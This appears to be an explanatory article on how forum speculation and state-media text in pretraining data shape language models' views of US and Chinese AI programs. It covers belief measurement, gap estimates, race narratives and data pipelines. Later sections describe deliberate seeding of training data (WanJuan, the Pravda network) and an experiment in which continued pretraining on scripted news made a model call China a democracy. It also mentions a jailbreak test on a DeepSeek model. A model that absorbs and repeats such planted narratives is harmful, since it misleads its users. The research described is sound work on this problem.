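# How pretraining on forum speculation shapes language models' beliefs about rival nations' AI programs

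## What is a language model's belief about another country's AI program?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, how far one country's AI companies trail another's and what the first country's government wants from the technology. The answers depend heavily on the text the model learned from. Much of that text comes from the web, including forum speculation, meaning unverified claims and predictions that people post on discussion sites, blogs and comment threads. Some of these posts repeat the race narrative, in which countries compete to reach advanced AI first and the winner gains lasting dominance.

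Researchers don't yet know whether models pick up stereotyped or hostile beliefs about rival countries from forum text. No published study seems to isolate this text and measure its effect on what a model believes about a rival's AI program, so the evidence comes from related research, mostly on the United States and China. Models from either country may have a distorted picture of the other's AI.

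### How training gives a model its picture of the world

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes it, the developer feeds the model the opening of a passage, perhaps from a Wikipedia article, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A sentence about Beijing's plans goes through the same procedure. Developers can filter their sources beforehand, but the procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

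Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chat model, the assistant that the public uses. Developers train the model on example conversations and on preference feedback. To give this feedback, people rate several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. A company's instructions and its raters' tastes can influence the model at this stage, so researchers compare the base and chat versions of the same model to find out where a national slant comes from.

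Continued pretraining means training a finished base model further on extra documents, again by predicting the next token. Pretraining a large model from scratch to test each hypothesis would cost far too much, so a researcher takes a finished model, trains it on a batch of documents about some subject and compares its answers before and after.

Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Later news reaches the model only if a user or a search tool adds it to the prompt.

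### What "belief" means here

Some researchers doubt that a system built to predict sequences of words can believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the doubters infer how a system works from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models do so, and would look for the answer in internal states that represent claims as true or false and help determine the output.

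Research on national slant mostly studies models' outputs. In this research, a model's belief is the probability or answer it gives consistently across wordings, languages and contexts, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. By this definition, a model that describes China's AI program as aggressive under one wording and defensive under another has no belief on the matter. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examined this kind of consistency, including whether answers stayed the same under paraphrase and whether changing one belief correctly changed the others that follow from it.

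Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this consistency. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They used 16 different prompts for each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model that explained all 16 responses to a case with a single hidden number between 0 and 1. For the most capable models, the hidden number, estimated from some of the responses, ranked the remaining ones correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. The rankings were much less accurate for weaker models.

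Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined, so asking for a number is a reasonable way to measure a belief. Weaker models showed framing effects and often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Stated probabilities also depended on the reasoning a model wrote before answering, which accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case in two models examined for this. A single reply is therefore a weak measurement, and a careful study repeats the question many times.

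None of these cases concerned a country's AI program, and in each one the prompt included the evidence. A model's belief about China's AI program rests mostly on what the model learned in training. Such beliefs may be less coherent than those Smolin and Wilder tested.

### Four ways of reading a belief

A researcher with access to a model's output probabilities can give it an unfinished sentence about Chinese AI and compare the probabilities of "behind" and "ahead" as the next word. This works even on base models. A stricter method is a forced choice, in which the prompt offers two answers, A and B, and the researcher reads the probability of each. Free answers are closest to what a policy analyst would see, but someone has to grade their content and tone. Stated forecasts, such as "30 percent by December", are the easiest to score later.

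Forced-choice studies often report their results in log-odds. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used short scenarios with two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters B's airspace, B shoots it down, and they dispute whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent calculate

log P(A) − log P(B)

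and average over both orders of the two countries, because models can favour whichever option comes first. They also ask which country acted *less* justifiably. A real preference should flip between the two questions, and their main analysis keeps only the scenarios in which it usually does. A result of 0 means no preference. The logarithm is the natural one, so +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, or 73 percent against 27, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Favourability, the strength with which a model sides with one country over another, usually comes in these units.

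The ratio can mislead when a model gives little probability to either permitted answer. One base model in the study, Mistral 7B, put only 0.04 percent of its probability on A and B combined. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a reading near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have no preference or may have one that this kind of question fails to bring out. A model could also side with China in a dispute over airspace without expecting China to lead in AI, so favourability is at best indirect evidence of such expectations.

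### Facts, intentions and forecasts

Beliefs about a rival's AI program come in three kinds, and they differ in how far anyone can check them.

How far Chinese models trail American ones is a question of fact, but sources measure the gap differently. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers only open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is limited to the hacking skills of one model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reports in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage.

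| Comparison | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, on CAISI's tests | China about 8 months behind | April 2026 | CAISI |
| The same model, on results DeepSeek reported | China about 2 months behind | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | China 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) | From 2023; listed models run to December 2025 | Epoch AI |
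| Leading open models only | China ahead | December 2024 to January 2026 | *The ATOM Report* |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the best US models 28.5 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Top models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure | China about 3% behind, down from 15% early in the year | After September 2026 | China Daily |

All six rows can be true at once because they make different comparisons. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, while CAISI fixed its set before seeing results and included tests that are not public. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Many strong Chinese models are open-weight, so a careless reader could mistake that lag for the gap between the countries. A researcher can mark a model's reply right or wrong once the question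 names the models, the test and the date.

Whether Beijing seeks AI dominance is a question about intention, and no published number settles it. Speeches, budgets and chip purchases are relevant evidence, but a government that wants supremacy might well buy the same chips as one that fears dependence on foreign technology. Officials may also disagree among themselves. Researchers can therefore score a model's belief about Beijing's aims only indirectly. They can compare it with the range of expert opinion, or derive a prediction from it about something observable. They can also ask pairs of questions that differ only in the country named, to test whether a model attributes ambition to Beijing on evidence that would not lead it to attribute ambition to Washington. This method can detect unequal treatment but can't show which of the two answers is wrong.

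A forecast has no answer yet, but it will get one if someone fixes the terms in advance. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. Before grading the prediction, the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that a win on a narrow subtask would not be enough. Kimi K3 then took first place on a web development leaderboard run by the evaluator Arena. The State of AI Report graded the prediction a hit, while noting that this was not an overall lead. That grade was looser than the earlier rule, so a forecaster who had relied on the rule could reasonably object.

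### Bias, stereotypes and stale knowledge

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tests models against UN Security Council records and separates two meanings of "bias". Bias can mean the distance between a model's picture of the world and reality, or the distance between that picture and an ideal, usually equal treatment. If a model predicts that people from developing countries have less schooling than people from developed ones, and statistics agree, the model is unbiased in the first sense but biased in the second.

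Research on gender and race generally defines bias as unequal treatment, since people have a claim to equal treatment. Choi and colleagues argue that for states, bias is better defined as a departure from reality, because states behave differently from one another and a model that assumed they were all alike would be less realistic. This definition also fits the ordinary idea of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. So a model is not biased merely because it gives different answers about Chinese and American AI. But this definition requires a known reality to compare the answers with, and there is none for intentions. Choi and colleagues had the same problem with questions such as which country is more uncooperative, and used countries' actual votes as a substitute.

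A stereotype here is a belief about a country that departs from the evidence in a consistent direction and resists contrary evidence. A sound base rate, an expectation based on how often something has happened before, can resemble a stereotype. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 on was American. At the end of 2025, a language model could reasonably have used this record to give a Chinese lab a low chance of leading the index a month later, even though that estimate would have been unflattering to China.

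The other is stale knowledge. A model with a cutoff in December 2025 might still answer "seven months" in autumn 2026, though the figures had moved quickly that year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described in July how Kimi K3 had upset the comfortable American estimate of a six-to-12-month lag. The cyber tests published a week later still put Kimi K3 well behind, so even a fully informed model should not have concluded that America's lead was gone.

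A researcher can distinguish outdated beliefs, beliefs that rest on a base rate, and stereotypes by asking about periods before the training cutoff, where outdated knowledge can't explain an error, and by adding current evidence to the prompt. Given that evidence, an outdated belief should change, a base-rate belief should change in proportion to the evidence, and a stereotype should barely change. The direction of a model's errors may also help identify their source. When Chinese models are catching up, outdated knowledge leads a model to understate Chinese capability, whereas an alarmist race narrative would presumably lead it to overstate the threat. The two errors could partly cancel, making the model look accurate on average.

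### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated model gives a 70 percent probability occur. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If 30 percent of some class of events happen, a forecaster who answers "30 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which of those events will happen.

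The Brier score also rewards telling events apart. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Here are three invented questions with the same deadline: Will a Chinese lab lead a named index? Will a Chinese company release an open model above a given score? Will Beijing ban the release of open models? In this example, only the second happens.

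| Question | Model X | Outcome | Squared error | Model Y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the index | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Release the model | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Ban open releases | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.22** | | **0.04** |

Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25, and model X does only slightly better. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration, which requires many forecasts at each level of probability.

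Paying human forecasters by their Brier score rewards honesty. If a person's real probability for an event is p and the person reports x, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x equals p. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this incentive does not carry over to language models, which cannot receive the payment. For a model, the score measures the accuracy of the number it outputs, and whether that number matches its other answers needs a separate check like the one Smolin and Wilder ran.

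Squaring also removes the sign of each error. A model that always overstates a rival's progress can get the same score as one that always understates it, so a test for stereotypes must also measure the direction of the errors. The score also depends on who judges the outcome. A model that had given the State of AI Report's prediction a 20 percent chance would score 0.04 on that question under the rule explained beforehand, but 0.64 under the grade the report later gave.

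## What do forums claim about rival AI programs, and how much of it reaches training data?

English-language forums contain a few stock claims about China's AI program, some of which contradict each other. One is that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Others are that China will steal American models, that it can only copy what others invent, or that it will ignore safety. A corresponding claim in Chinese media is that American calls for caution are a way to hold China back. Officials, company heads and newspapers made many of these claims first, and forum users repeat and dispute them.

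### Racing towards AGI

The claim that America is in an AI race with China is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in a widely read essay that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

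In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (Lovely, 2024) found no evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report, which mentioned AGI only a few times, always in sections urging the United States to build it. Lovely did not assert that China wasn't racing, but he compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviets led in missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

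Lovely's article drew a long comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had reported after meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. In Gwern's summary, Chinese science rewards safe, incremental work, the leadership worries more about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and China expects to catch up cheaply after any American breakthrough. "There is no race," Gwern wrote. Gwern relayed Hsu's report inexactly, equating the "quiet confidence" that Hsu had found in China with apathy. Hsu had described people who were sure that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise. Lovely then pasted the comment under his article, so a model trained on that page learns to predict both the claim and its denial.

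In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote a month-by-month scenario of the race. In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind its fictional American rival, OpenBrain. China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research and directs most new chips to one guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights (trained parameters) of OpenBrain's model, and do so in 2027.

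A disclaimer at the top presents this as one of many possible futures, but the story is told matter-of-factly in the present tense. Developers usually cut long pages into pieces for training, so the disclaimer may end up in a different piece from the description of the theft. Readers also quote passages without the disclaimer. In a LessWrong thread later in 2025, one participant pasted the whole description of the site at Tianwan.

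### Imitation and safety

That thread belonged to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025), a post published after DeepSeek's models surprised many Americans. It collected predictions that had underrated China. The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, for example, had seen "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", and another user had written that China lacked the resources and the interest to compete for AGI. According to the post, such predictions were "confidently wrong in a specific direction", which is close to the definition of a stereotype in the previous section.

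Several people on the list objected. Leahy replied that when he spoke, two years earlier, only American companies had been stoking the race. Lovely pointed out that he had questioned the evidence without making a prediction. The author also picked the quotations with hindsight, so they can't show what LessWrong users as a group believed. They do show that forum text errs in both directions about China. A model could learn from Aschenbrenner that China is about to surge, and from Leahy that it doesn't matter. The thread also contains hostility towards the West, including a pasted passage that mocks "Westoids" and insists that China was never appreciably behind in generative AI.

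The claim that China will ignore safety has a more careful version. In April 2023 Chinese regulators had proposed rules for AI, and some Western readers hoped that Beijing might accept a treaty to limit it. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), writing from China, dismissed the document as "a PR statement". Lao Mein argued that domestic rules for nuclear power are no sign that a country wants nuclear disarmament, and that "China wants to win." One commenter complained that the post had almost no evidence, such as links to Chinese newspapers. Another, who had done business in China, thought its leaders were better placed than Western ones to understand technical risks because many of them are engineers. A third had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments.

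The record since then is mixed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing had been drafting a general AI law since 2023, had backed a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and had published a plan for international governance that called for safe and controllable AI. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese labs test and safeguard their models less than American ones, but not the broader claim that Beijing ignores AI safety.

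Claims about other countries are sparse by comparison. Russia tends to be named second, after China, as when Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. In the 2025 thread, India, the United Arab Emirates and Europe appear only in a list of places that might not agree to a pause. Models therefore have much less text about these countries' AI programs to form stereotypes from, and researchers have less to test. LessWrong is a small forum with unusual preoccupations, and its mix of views may differ a good deal from that of Reddit or Hacker News.

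### The Chinese counterpart

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times interviewed Chinese experts who saw no real disagreement between the two men and thought both wanted to contain China. The telecoms specialist Ma Jihua called the talk of slowing down a way to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, and Li Yong, a trade researcher, called it a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive lead. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted the article in English as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), so the claim is now also on the English-language web.

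Part of this is accurate. Amodei's letter did urge tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models, and both measures would hold China back. Whether he intended that is a separate question, and the experts infer his motive from who would benefit. American commentators often reason about Beijing in the same way. Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down", which anyone can check later without knowing what Amodei intended.

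Claims about AI rivalry can be softened or dropped when they reach the Chinese-language web. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) surveyed news outlets, video platforms, forums and blogs in the first days after the scenario came out. Many reports covered only the technical predictions and left out China, DeepCent and the race. Mentions of Chinese espionage were often softened or missing, though personal blogs and small video channels kept more of them. A model trained on Chinese text about *AI 2027* could therefore learn a version of the scenario that is about superhuman software and hardly mentions China. The survey covered only about four days of reaction to a single text, and its evidence of censorship is indirect.

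### How far behind is Chinese AI?

The average lag of seven months is more dependable than the figure for any one model, because scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have a wide margin of error. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, scored 145.3, so by that measure Alibaba had not caught up with o3 after five months. But the range for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, which includes the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December.

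Later estimates point in different directions. During 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month gap for open-weight models, citing Mozilla. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and action against copying. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measures the gap in percent, found it shrinking. It averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), then fell to 9 percent in May, 6 percent in June and about 3 percent by the time of China Daily's report in October. A percentage gap can shrink just because the leading models are nearing the top of a test's scale, even if the time between them stays the same. These figures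 don't fit the old forum view that China is too far behind to matter, though they don't put China ahead overall either.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that one of China's largest AI data centres draws 170 megawatts and has computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was about 7 percent of that of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would make Colossus 2 equal to more than a million H100s.

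Chip production explains much of the difference. By one estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei will make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI looked at a likely loophole, the smuggling of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. In 2028 Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent.

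In 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, offered an explanation for how Chinese models could trail American ones by only months when China has far less computing power. It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, but American chips are spread over many rival companies. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's share, a single Chinese project would have 10 percent of the world's computing power, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American one, and so might stay three to six months behind. Chinese labs have stayed close without such pooling, so it can't explain why the gap has been small so far.

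Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, explains part of it. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it differs from the theft of weights in *AI 2027*, though forum users can easily confuse the two. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters reported in November that, in talks with the Americans, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

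In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They wanted to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A Chinese lab that relies on American models would presumably slow down too, but a self-sufficient one could overtake them. The claim that China can only copy is therefore too strong, but how much it copies is a real question, and there is no public figure for it.

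### What does Beijing want?

In the 2025 LessWrong thread, Lovely proposed judging whether a government is racing to AGI by looking for dramatic action, such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in projects it owns or has under contract. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* rejects this definition and argues that China had already caught up without a central project, so there was a race regardless of what Beijing had ordered. Much of the dispute over China's intentions depends on which definition a writer uses.

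Lovely's test gives a fairly clear result. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power as of May 2026. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into industry, where it might raise growth and make up for an ageing workforce. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near. They argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification.

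Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race for decisive and lasting advantage a "dangerous fiction", because each side may start racing if it believes the other already is. Companies also profit from the idea of a race. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to the publication Transformer. OpenAI's recommendations for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

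Anthropic argues that the contest is real. According to its paper, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the CCP already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang. The Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Executives at Chinese labs complain that a shortage of American chips is holding them back, which suggests they want to reach the frontier. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the export controls it recommends. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, so its criticism of the race story doesn't serve its funder's obvious interest.

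The two camps contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Anthropic also rejects the word "race", because there is no finish line after which one side has won, and an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, criticizes the race narrative for the same reason. They disagree on whether a lead lasts. Anthropic expects it to grow, since more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and AI increasingly does the research itself. Critics reply that knowledge leaks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, and that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price. Both camps cite distillation, which Anthropic wants Washington to stop and critics see as a reason why no lead can last.

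The sceptics may also be looking for the wrong evidence, because China could pursue AGI without giant data centres if Beijing doubts that larger language models lead to it. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a project in Wuhan that pursues AGI through AI agents that learn by interacting with a physical environment. The project is due to expand nationwide. Lovely himself concluded after DeepSeek's success that the CCP had become more interested in AGI.

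Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump afterwards mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary announced an agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. The meeting is some evidence against the claim that Beijing refuses to discuss safety, but a government that intended to race could have said the same things.

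A well-informed model's answers should therefore reflect that China's leadership wants the country to be a leading AI power, that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that there is little public evidence of a state crash program to build it first. The unqualified claim that "China is racing to AGI" omits how little public evidence there is of such a program, while Gwern's "There is no race" omits the ambitions of the leadership and the companies.

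### From a forum post to a training set

Most forum posts that reach a model get there through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public web pages and gives the copies away. Developers extract the text from these pages, discard what looks like spam, remove duplicates, and mix the rest with other material such as books and code. Some developers also add forum archives directly. A few open training sets list these archives separately, which gives a minimum figure for how much forum text the sets contain.

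| Training set | Publisher | How forum text gets in | Listed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | EleutherAI | Hacker News archive, plus general web pages | Hacker News about 0.5% |
| Dolma (2024) | Allen Institute for AI | Reddit archive, plus general web pages | Reddit about 3% |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | DataComp-LM | General web pages only | None |
| FineWeb (2024) | Hugging Face | General web pages only | None |

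The true shares are higher, because the general web pages include blogs, comment threads and smaller forums. To estimate the shares for DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb, a researcher would have to sort the pages by web address or type.

Reddit makes up three percent of Dolma, or nearly 90 billion tokens. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of those tokens concern American or Chinese AI, but most Reddit threads are about other things. Dolma's Reddit archive ends in March 2023, so it has no posts about DeepSeek's breakthrough or *AI 2027*. A model trained on that archive could have learned the older claim that China lags hopelessly, but not the alarm that followed.

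Forums also influence which other web pages enter training data. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected only web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. DCLM-Baseline used a filter trained to recognise good text, with examples that included popular answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. The filter kept about a tenth of the pages it scored. A confident, clearly written post about Beijing's plans might score well, because such a filter rates how a page reads and cannot check its claims.

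Duplication gives some posts more weight than others. Gwern's comment of November 2024 appeared on LessWrong and under Lovely's article. Larks (2024) reposted almost all of it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and at least one other site mirrors that repost. Gwern then published a reworded version as an essay, *'Winning' AI Arms Races*. The usual tools for removing duplicates compare whole pages by the short runs of words they share. FineWeb's makers, for instance, aimed to remove pages that were about 75 percent alike. That would probably remove the mirror, but the comment makes up less than half of Lovely's page, so that page would remain as a separate document. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that Common Crawl copied in several months can appear several times.

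Even so, the quantities are tiny. A hundred copies of a 1,000-token comment would be one part in 30 million of a training set the size of Dolma. Experiments would have to show whether so little text could change what a model believes. The same claims also reach training sets through the press, so a developer who removed every forum from the training data would still leave the race narrative in it. Lovely noted that far more people would read the short Reuters story with Helberg's quotation than the commission's long report, and news sites reprint Reuters stories widely.

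Outsiders can't make even these rough estimates for the models that most people use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. The other leading closed labs don't publish a breakdown by source either. Reddit began to restrict free access to its data in 2023 and licensed it to Google and OpenAI in 2024, so those two companies can obtain recent Reddit posts that open projects struggle to get. They haven't disclosed how much of this text they use in pretraining or how heavily they weight it.

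### Text meant for models

Governments have begun to supply training text deliberately. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, 2026) describes WanJuan, a free dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers subjects such as history, law and current events. Its makers designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values" and offer it in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese as well as Chinese. A national plan calls on China to share such datasets worldwide. Beijing also has practical reasons to do so, since Chinese labs lack good data. Developers can decide whether to use WanJuan because it is public and carries its maker's name, but they collect state media articles along with the rest of the web. A study in Nature that Pierson and Wang describe links those articles to more favourable answers about Beijing when users ask in Chinese.

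Other efforts are less open. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes millions of articles a year on pages that few people seem to read. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested in 2025 that the network might be aimed at the crawlers that gather text for language models. Its articles are mostly about the war in Ukraine and Western politics. There is no comparable public evidence of a covert network flooding the web with claims about a rival's AI program.

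## Can text seen in pretraining change what a model says about a country?

The best evidence concerns Chinese state media, not forums. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced government-written text from Chinese newspapers to training data and then to chatbots' answers. They changed the text a model learned from in only one of their six studies. In the other five, they looked for state text in training data or for the pattern of answers such text would probably produce.

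### State media in the training data

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda office, writes scripts for newspapers to print. Waight and colleagues combined about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

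Most matching pages shared only some passages with the state text, so a match doesn't mean that the whole page is propaganda. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86 percent of them contained copied wording, the other 95 percent. Only about 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so official phrasing had spread widely across the Chinese web. The military forum Tiexue was one of the ten largest sources in the Chinese part of CulturaX, with nearly 75,000 documents, but it was not among the ten sites with the most matches, which means that at most 2 percent of its pages matched.

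OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their chatbots' training data, so Waight and colleagues tested five of the companies' models for memorised phrases. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it completed the phrase almost exactly. The models completed 3 to nearly 10 percent of the phrases this way, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times, so state text was probably common in these models' training data.

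### Adding state media to a model

For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its pretraining data. They continued pretraining copies of it on different sets of Chinese documents. One copy got scripted news. Another got unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third got ordinary web pages of similar length without state phrasing. Every copy then went through the same post-training, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a copy trained without the extra documents.

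After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million, about two millionths of the amount Meta had used for pretraining. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 examples of web text both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

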